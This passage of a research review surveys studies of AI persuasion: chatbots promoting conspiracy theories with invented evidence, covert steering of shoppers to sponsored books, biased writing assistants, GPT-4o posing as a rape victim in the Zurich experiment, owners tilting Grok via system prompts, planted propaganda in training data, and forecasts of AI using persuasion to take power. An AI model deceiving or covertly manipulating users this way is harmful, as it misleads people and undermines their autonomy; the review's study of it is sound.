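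People gave up these beliefs when they heard the other side. Right after the first conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell to about 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but few people outside an experiment would get a correction within minutes, and someone who controlled the channel could block corrections entirely.

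Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. With that instruction, promoting a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. In the rest it still had some success, because it could pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

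The last experiment compared four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Participants were no more resistant to GPT-5.2 than to the other models, so whether they ended up misled depended mainly on how the developer had built the model.

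People were more careful about what they would say in public. After a model argued against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by about 9 points, which could have been chance. It did not clearly rise with the other models. The posts were only an exercise, but the result suggests that private belief can change faster than public speech when people risk looking foolish.

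Politics, religion and age had little to do with how easily people were persuaded. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. The result for frequent users gives some reason to doubt that familiarity alone will make people easier to persuade, though frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

Models can also help counter new rumours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work on corrections to cover conspiracy theories about events still in the news.

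### Warnings and disclosed intent

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from its influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. They might argue back more over a political question they cared about.

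Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them seems more useful than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 1,500 people in Britain in the last week of July 2026. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label, while others learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. The chatbot had the same persuasive instructions for everyone. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the chatbot's effect on political opinions. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply the week after the study, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not when it is meant to persuade them.

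*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short, general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. One of its studies also added information about the model's particular motives.

*Just the Facts* found no clear benefit from a warning for conspiracy theories. A standard conversation lowered belief by about 11 points, compared with about 9 when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the effect. But there may also be a real difference between conspiracy theories and politics. Knowing the speaker's aim is a good reason to be wary of a political argument, which depends heavily on which facts the speaker selects, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the moon landings took place.

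Disclosure left much of a chatbot's influence on shoppers intact. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. When a chatbot secretly steered them towards sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one. In another version, the researchers warned participants and marked the sponsored books, but people using the chatbot still picked them far more often than people who were simply shown the books. Choosing a free book matters little, so participants had less reason to resist than they would in an argument about politics.

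A warning may also wear off before the message does, as readers' distrust of the source did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

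## Chatbots as the channel through which people read, write and learn

An AI system can influence people without arguing for anything. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a pension reform, it chooses which facts to include. When someone asks it to improve a social media post, it supplies wording that readers will take for the writer's own. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, notes that sociologists have stressed the limits of media influence since the 1950s. But experiments suggest that chatbots may influence people mainly through how they select and present information.

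### How many people use chatbots, and for what

By early 2026, 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Young people use AI for more purposes. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) with a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the columns is only partly due to age.

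| Use | US adults | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | about 40% | 82% |
| Advice | 10% (with emotional support) | 68% |
| News | 13% | – |
| Companionship | 4% | 33% |

Pew asked only about chatbots. AP-NORC asked Americans in July 2025 about AI in general, and 60% said they used it to find information at least some of the time (Florida Politics, *How U.S. adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling*). Some of them were probably thinking of the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which also reach people who never open a chatbot. Politics is a less common use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to.

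In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, just over half of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Estimates of daily use vary widely. In Gallup's survey, about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* puts daily use at 36% among American teenagers, 46% among Brazilians and 20% among the French.

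Many young Europeans also confide in chatbots. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. About 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about their mental health and personal problems, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends.

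Wide use of AI does not mean that people trust it or that use will keep growing. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) finds that use is levelling off among young Americans and that they are becoming less optimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 14% expected a positive one.

### Writing with a biased assistant

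In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could accept them by pressing a key. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured, on a five-point scale, than those of people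 who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions moved towards that position, so seeing the suggestions may be enough to change people's views.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views again moved towards the assistant's. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or immediately after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

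Warnings surprisingly failed here, though they gave some protection against chatbots that argued openly about politics. People may discount an opponent's argument more easily than a sentence they have just written. Psychologists have long known that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have said or done. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test why the shift happened. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation, that writers respond to the assistant's ideas before they have worked out their own.

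These experiments show what a deliberately biased assistant can do in one session. Nobody has measured whether the effect lasts for months or grows when someone uses the same assistant every day.

### What ordinary assistants do to political writing

Commercial assistants also change how writers come across, even without instructions to favour a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

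About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and slightly less angry when they used AI. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI tends to do this did not lead them to edit more or choose their own text more often.

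Telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. The researchers got better results by having the model write several versions and using a second model to choose the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that made its assistant more faithful to users' positions could therefore lose users to a competitor whose assistant was less faithful.

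The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did. This advantage came from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across. Paragraphs in which it had changed this little were not clearly more persuasive than the human ones.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models consistently shift opinions in one direction. The researchers, from Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics while keeping the original meaning. All nine still shifted the opinions on nearly every topic. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and legal abortion and less favourable to atheism.

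The two studies point to different effects on public debate. If AI makes everyone sound more extreme, the two sides seem further apart but the average stays the same, whereas the average moves if AI tilts all posts the same way. The evidence for a tilt is less direct, because Tsirtsis and colleagues measured opinions with software that compared each post with examples from both sides, while Röttger and colleagues used human readers.

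Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a model of how small edits could add up on a social network. Each person has an original opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and repeatedly adjusts it towards what friends seem to think:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in friends' posts

Here λ is the person's stubbornness. The AI edits every post, pulling the opinion x it expresses towards a fixed point ν:

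opinion in the edited post = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence one another equally, the final change in average opinion is

first change × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose average opinion is 0.4, the AI pulls posts towards 0.8, and m is 0.9. The first edit moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. With λ at 0.3, the final change is 1.9 times as large, and average opinion settles at about 0.48. With λ at 0.1, the final change is 4.7 times as large, and a population that was mostly against ends up slightly in favour, at 0.59.

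The researchers measured the tilt in posts on abortion that Gemma had edited, then simulated its spread through a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. With 60% of the users letting Gemma edit their posts, the final change was up to 8.9 times the initial one. But the researchers chose how stubborn the simulated users were, and those users never grew suspicious of their friends' edited posts.

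### How someone can tilt a model's answers

A chatbot's answer depends on several stages, and different people can interfere with each.

- Pretraining: the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Views that appear often in the collection become more likely to appear in its answers.
- Fine-tuning: the company trains the model on examples and ratings of good answers. Its guidelines for raters can define what a good answer about abortion is.
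- The system prompt: the company gives the model hidden instructions before each conversation, which it can change for all users within minutes.
- Search: many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, so anyone who publishes enough pages on a subject may supply the facts.
- Filters: separate software can block a question or delete an answer.

A company controls all of these stages for its own product, and a government can tell the company what to do. Outsiders can only add text to the web and hope that a model learns from it or finds it.

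A government that controls its country's press can influence models without intending to. In 2025 Hannah Waight and colleagues reported that Chinese state-scripted news appeared in a large public collection of training text. When they trained an open model on more of this news, it answered questions about China's government more favourably. Commercial models were also more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. Similarly, across countries, the less free the press was, the more the models' answers in the country's own language favoured its government. The comparison between languages could partly reflect what ordinary people write, since they may admire their government or be afraid to criticise it. The training experiment does not have this problem, because the text added was state-scripted news.

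Planting text seems to have worked less well so far. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles that few people read, apparently to reach search engines and AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots with different questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on obscure subjects that better sources had not covered. NewsGuard had asked about falsehoods it already knew the network was spreading, so its figure is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions.

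The best-documented cases of an owner changing a chatbot's answers involve Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July it praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. Between May and 11 July, more than half of the answers moved to the right, but about a third moved to the left, so the company's control was far from precise.

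Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a subtler bias in Grok to a single instruction. X, the social network Musk owns, lets users ask Grok to explain a post. The researchers ran X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements agreed with it and 10% contradicted it. When a post opposed them, most statements agreed with it and 4% contradicted it.

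They repeated the test, leaving out one of the four guidelines each time. Without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. The instruction does not mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that such a bias is probably legal in the European Union. The AI Act has strict rules for systems intended to influence votes, but X's feature has no such stated purpose.

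China regulates the content of chatbot answers directly. Since August 2023, public chatbots there have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. The standard also limits refusals of harmless questions, so a company cannot comply by blocking everything political. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, compared with under 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. Foreign companies that run a Chinese model on their own computers avoid the filters on the Chinese service, but the model still has what it learned in training.

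American and European models mostly lean left on the usual measures. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make almost 2.5 million prompts. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models it tested were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. In another 2025 study, Sean Westwood and colleagues had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and even Democrats often agreed. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

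A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict how it edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the two. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but made other people's posts about it less favourable. None of these measures shows how much a model's leanings affect its users.

### Do shared models make people more alike?

If millions of people read and write through a few similar models, their views could converge even if no company wants this. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than their ratings of the human-written ones on 22 of 29 measures. One reason is that AI helped weak writers most, so part of the lost variety was in skill rather than opinion.

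The way companies train models may be partly responsible. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in 2023 that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained on human ratings, but not when they used an earlier model without that training. Competing companies train their models in similar ways. When Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT also changed how writers came across, mostly in the same directions. Switching to a rival model may therefore restore less variety than expected.

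But models do not always narrow people's ideas. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those earlier suggestions came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, though individuals were no more creative. In 2025 Dustin Wright and colleagues compared the factual claims that 27 models made about the same topics. Newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, but nearly all the models gave less variety than a simple web search.

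Companies and users can also choose different slants. On abortion, Gemma's edits and X's explanations leaned in opposite directions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told a model to take a conservative viewpoint, its tilt in favour of abortion weakened or reversed. If people choose models that agree with them, the population could keep a wide range of opinions while each person hears fewer of them. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, expect culture to become harder to predict because the models researchers use to measure it now also help change it.

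Outside the laboratory, the clearest changes so far are in wording. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks and podcasts began to use words common in its output, such as "delve", more often. This suggests that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary even when they are not using the chatbot, though their opinions have not necessarily changed.

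A natural experiment on how chatbots affect opinions would need similar groups with and without access to them for years. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, which created a very short natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, as more Italians used software to get around the block.

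## Whether these cases are a guide to AI: the arguments so far

Researchers began to argue about AI persuasion several years before chatbots were good at it. Those who were worried pointed to printing and radio, which seemed to have helped new ideologies spread, while sceptics pointed to the many propaganda campaigns that had failed.

### Early warnings

In 2020 the leading language model was GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, nevertheless expected AI to improve a range of "persuasion tools". Some would study audiences or choose what people saw in their news feeds. Others would talk to people directly or coach a human persuader through a conversation.

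He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences against them to get better, so that society would become only somewhat worse at working out what is true. He gave a 5% chance that the tools would prove a more important problem than AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He also thought that movements would use the tools on their own followers as well as on outsiders, leaving fewer, more powerful ideologies. One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave.

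Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI's persuasive ability would improve gradually. Early studies found models about as persuasive as people, and the best models now beat experts in text conversations. He also expected AI to learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. So far, tailoring arguments to the individual has made them little more persuasive, while supplying more facts has helped a lot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that a short warning gave people some protection, but earlier research has not found that labelling a message "AI-generated" makes it less persuasive. Nobody has shown that AI is making ideologies fewer or stronger.

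In 2021 Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, tried to define how persuasive an AI would have to be to matter. She doubted that brief contact with an untrusted stranger could change anything important, because people have evolved to resist manipulation. Friends and partners have much more influence, but a human persuader has limited time for each person, a limit that AI would remove.

Barnes imagined an AI companion that half of people would become attached to within months, and that would influence their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. She also imagined an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that half of people would turn to it for other advice and let it filter their news. She gave each a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term plans of its own. She gave only a 15% chance to an AI that could make half of people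 trust it above all other sources, even after they were warned that it might lie.

In her pessimistic scenario, 30% of young single people would regularly talk to an AI companion five years later. Gallup found a similar figure in 2026, when 33% of young people had used AI for companionship, but it counted people who had only tried it as well as regular users. No experiment has compared the influence of an AI companion with that of a partner or close friend, so the more important part of her forecast remains untested.

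One reply to Barnes suggested a simpler danger, that by 2026 AI might make censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any lovable chatbots. China now requires chatbots to refuse many political questions, so part of its censorship is automatic. But there is no good measurement of how much cheaper censorship has become, and no evidence that AI has doubled the effect of propaganda anywhere.

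### Why people may be hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made the most developed sceptical case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues from evolution that communication can only last if listeners check what they hear. If people believed whatever they heard, others would exploit them, and they would soon do better by not listening at all. In Mercier's account, listeners compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh any arguments. They reject a message that clashes with their beliefs unless they have reason to trust the speaker or hear a good argument.

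Mercier argues that propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they already think or want to hear, so it mostly follows opinion. He adds that many people who repeat an absurd rumour don't act as though it were true. They may repeat it to entertain others or show which side they are on.

Much of the historical evidence fits the view that people resist messages that conflict with what they already believe. Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews only where antisemitism was already strong. The American army's films taught soldiers facts but hardly made them more willing to fight, and Chinese prisons converted very few Westerners. The evidence on schooling fits less well. Fifty years later, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than other Germans, and new textbooks shifted Chinese pupils' views of their government. Children have fewer settled beliefs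 to check a teacher's claims against, and they usually have good reason to trust teachers.

In 2023 Mercier, Sacha Altay and the media researcher Felix Simon applied this thinking to generative AI. They argued that making misinformation easier to produce would have little effect, because the internet already offers far more of it than people want to read.

Mercier's theory is compatible with chatbots being persuasive. He thinks good arguments can change minds, especially in conversation, where the speaker can answer each objection, and chatbots can do that. The greater difficulty for his theory is that people seem bad at noticing when a chatbot is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely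 associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

A defender of Mercier could answer that the participants had little at stake and no time to check anything. People may be more careful about a claim when they could lose money or a friendship by believing it. This is plausible, but such care would offer little protection on political and moral questions, where a mistaken belief seldom harms the person who holds it.

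### Strong in experiments, hard to find in elections

By 2026 the sceptics had to explain why the strong effects found in experiments were not visible outside them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The costs support this. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Generating a chatbot's replies costs almost nothing, so most of the money must go on finding people who will talk to it. A more eloquent model would lower the cost per persuaded voter only if it persuaded more of the people who talked to it.

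Few people seem willing to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, gives a figure of 73 out of 8,000. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted replied to its texting chatbot. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

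Tadepalli also looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five. Some got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

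This is good evidence that AI did not transform the election, but it cannot rule out smaller effects. Fox News added about half a point to the Republican vote in its early years, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect of that size. An advertisement made with AI also lacks the long, fact-filled conversation that made the chatbots in the experiments persuasive. The influence operations that OpenAI first described used older models.

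Fears about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, have also largely not come true so far. Kotran had earlier warned that deepfakes could cause a series of crises. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026), he quotes a report from Harvard's Ash Center, which had found by late October no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI could make public debate more moderate.

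### Replies to the sceptics

The argument from attention applies best to campaigns that have to interrupt people. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, because they come to it with questions. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform and can choose what people see, so his evidence does not count against that kind of influence.

Such a company would not have to argue openly either. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbot summaries written in response to simple questions about historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. But having people's attention is not enough if the subject seldom comes up, which may be why hidden arguments changed users' opinions so little in Kalla's eight-week trial.

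A different reply is that experiments understate what AI can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that a real manipulator could ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments of the kind posted on Reddit's forum for changing minds. In OpenAI's test, raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the secret University of Zurich experiment, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, it reached the 98th percentile at actually changing users' minds. The two tests measured different things, so we cannot attribute the gap to lying alone.

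Even so, Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes getting attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. He ranks it there because its effects outside experiments have been so small. He also points out that the fundraising experiment concerned fractions of a pound, so it may be weak evidence about larger donations. Under his broad definition, overcoming the obstacle Simon describes is one more skill that AI could learn. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether better models would overcome it.

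Linch's later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), argues that AI could soon exceed the best humans at persuasion. He worries that this ability might help AI systems take power, and that even without a takeover it could entrench preferences people would have given up after better reflection. There is still little evidence for superhuman persuasion in this broad sense, and nobody has run a good test of whether an AI can found a movement or keep someone's trust for years.

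Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned with who would gain. If persuasive AI is expensive or restricted, rich organisations will benefit most. If everyone can use it, the companies that build the models still decide which positions a model will argue for. The researchers also see possible benefits. Small charities could compete with large ones, and people might be better informed if the models were more accurate than the campaigning they replaced. In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

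### What small effects add up to

Some simple arithmetic shows why the two sides can accept the same experiments and still disagree. Suppose that 5% of a population has one open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, that the conversation moves each of them by 21 points, as in Kalla's trial, and that half of the effect lasts. Average opinion then moves by

0.05 × 21 × 0.5 = 0.525 points.

That could decide a close election, but it is far from a mass change of values. Both assumptions are also generous. If only 15% of the effect lasts, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months, the shift is 0.16 points. If half the effect lasts but only 73 people in 8,000 agree to talk, the shift is about 0.1 points.

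Now suppose that a chatbot quietly pushes all its users in one direction and moves them by one point every eight weeks. If the pushes accumulated, opinion would move by

52 / 8 × 1 = 6.5 points a year.

That is nearly four times as fast as American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1996 and 2022.

Nobody has shown that such effects accumulate. Kalla's trial ended after eight weeks. Teng and colleagues had an even shorter follow-up, and they call for studies lasting months or years.

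If the effects fade, the total is much smaller. Let r be the share of the accumulated shift that survives each eight weeks. The shift stops growing when the new point only replaces what has faded, which happens at

1 / (1 − r) points.

If the effect faded at a steady rate that left 15% after ten months, r would be about 0.7, and the shift would level off at a little over 3 points. But in the experiments the effect faded quickly at first and more slowly later. If 15% of each push were permanent, that alone would add 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point a year, and the shift would not level off until most people had been persuaded. That would be faster than cohort replacement, which adds half a point a year when the young and the old differ by 30 points.

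Other assumptions make 6.5 points look too high. About half of American adults have used a chatbot, and many of those use one only rarely. Kalla's chatbot argued against each user's own view, so a company that pushed everyone toward the same view would have less effect on people who already held it. Users can also switch to another company's chatbot.

Hiding the aim can also make persuasion less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the share of shoppers who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7% when the model was told to hide that it was trying to persuade them. But 40.7% is still a large share, and a company has many more opportunities to recommend a product than to bring up an economic policy.

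### Values that drift or freeze

Some researchers think the larger danger does not depend on persuasion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people. Employers needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas could spread only through human minds. If AI takes over these roles, these institutions could go on running while responding less and less to what people want.

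People have always created, taught and consumed culture, so an idea that badly harmed or bored its followers had trouble spreading. If AI systems write much of what people read, and increasingly read one another's work, that check weakens. Values could then drift in a direction that nobody chose. Economic changes could add to this, since the roles of worker and soldier may lose respect when people no longer fill them.

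The historical cases give this argument some support. Sugarcane farming helped end footbinding in Taiwan, and Japanese views of the family changed as people moved to the cities. People didn't need much persuading in either case. If AI changes how people earn a living, meet partners and bring up children, it could affect their values more through those changes than through anything a chatbot says.

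But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues is a chain of plausible steps that has not yet been tested empirically. The same history also includes successful resistance by workers, women and colonised peoples, who gained rights from institutions that had often ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those groups had power because others needed their labour and cooperation, and that AI might remove that need. Whether this worry is justified therefore depends mainly on how far AI replaces people.

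Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues described the opposite danger in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), that values might stop changing. Models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and later models learn from those people. Each round can look like new evidence for a belief, even though it partly repeats the round before. The researchers found that this loop could make a group confident in a false belief in simulations. They also studied records of real ChatGPT conversations and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions of the model came out.

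Those drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. A new version can attract different users or get people to use it for different tasks, and a narrower range of topics is not the same as a narrower range of values.

A chatbot trained on American writing of the 1980s would probably have treated same-sex marriage as odd or wrong. If most people had taken their moral advice from it, attitudes might have changed more slowly over the following decades. But gay people would still have come out to their families, and companies would have retrained the chatbot on newer writing. A chatbot is more likely to lock in a society's values if a company or government wants to keep the model's values as they are, or if people have few other sources of moral advice.

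A lock-in would also be hard to undo. As one reader wrote in response to Kokotajlo's essay, people who held the new values would not want to reverse the change.

### How AI compares with earlier channels

Santos, in *From the Big Lie to the Viral Lie*, argues that digital media amplify the old methods of propaganda without fundamentally changing them. He finds five of them in both Nazi propaganda and misinformation about COVID-19: simple messages, appeals to emotion, scapegoats, false authority and constant repetition. In his view, the algorithms that now choose what people see do much of what the Nazi state's media monopoly did.

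The techniques are similar, but this does not show that their effects are. Santos accepts that he cannot separate the effect of propaganda from the effects of economic crisis, existing antisemitism and dictatorship, but he still credits propaganda with the surge in the Nazi vote up to July 1932, before the party controlled the radio. The comparison also fits chatbots poorly, because the most persuasive models in the experiments relied on many factual claims rather than a few slogans.

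A comparison of separate features is more useful than asking whether AI is like propaganda in general.

| Feature | Earlier channels | Chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Nazi and Communist governments controlled nearly all legal media | Several companies compete in most countries, while China's government sets rules for all public chatbots there |
| Captive audience | Pupils, soldiers and prisoners had to listen | Users choose the chatbot and usually the subject |
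| Backing by force | Dissenters risked their jobs, freedom or lives | None in democracies |
| Exposure in childhood | Mission, Nazi and Communist schools taught children for years | Just over half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, but they also have teachers |
| Personal exchange | Friends, canvassers and Chinese study groups | Unlimited private conversation |
| Cost | Personal influence took a great deal of human time | Conversation is very cheap, but attention is not |
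| Changing every copy at once | Governments had to retrain teachers and replace books | A company can change its instructions for all users within minutes |

Chatbots in democracies lack the monopoly, captive audiences and force that the Nazi and Communist governments had. Their closest precedents are probably television channels such as Globo and Fox News, which people chose to watch for years. Researchers usually attribute a few percentage points of change to such channels, or a small part of a larger trend. In an authoritarian state, AI could add cheap personal conversation to the government's existing powers. The Chinese Communists needed study groups to draw out people's doubts, but a chatbot could question each citizen alone and record the answers.

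A chatbot would still lack some of what made those groups powerful. Members depended on one another and sometimes came to admire each other's sincerity, but people do not see a chatbot in the same way. Many participants in Tomaino's pilot studies thought that an AI could not really hold an opinion, which helps explain why people argue with it less. So a chatbot can be persuasive without the mutual trust that helped Christianity spread in Rome, but people who adopt an opinion because arguing seems pointless may drop it when a friend disagrees.

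A developer can change every copy of a chatbot at once, which was not possible with any earlier channel of influence. China took years to introduce its new politics textbooks, and occupied Japan had to rely on many of its old teachers. A developer does not have to rely on existing staff who might quietly ignore new instructions. The same speed makes mistakes easier to correct, as when xAI changed Grok's instructions after the chatbot praised Hitler.

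Influence is also harder to measure when it reaches everyone at once. Researchers could study the effects of the Chinese textbooks and Fox News because both reached some places before others. If a company changed its chatbot for everyone on the same day, researchers would have no unaffected group to compare its users with, unless the company had left some users on the old version and was willing to share the results.
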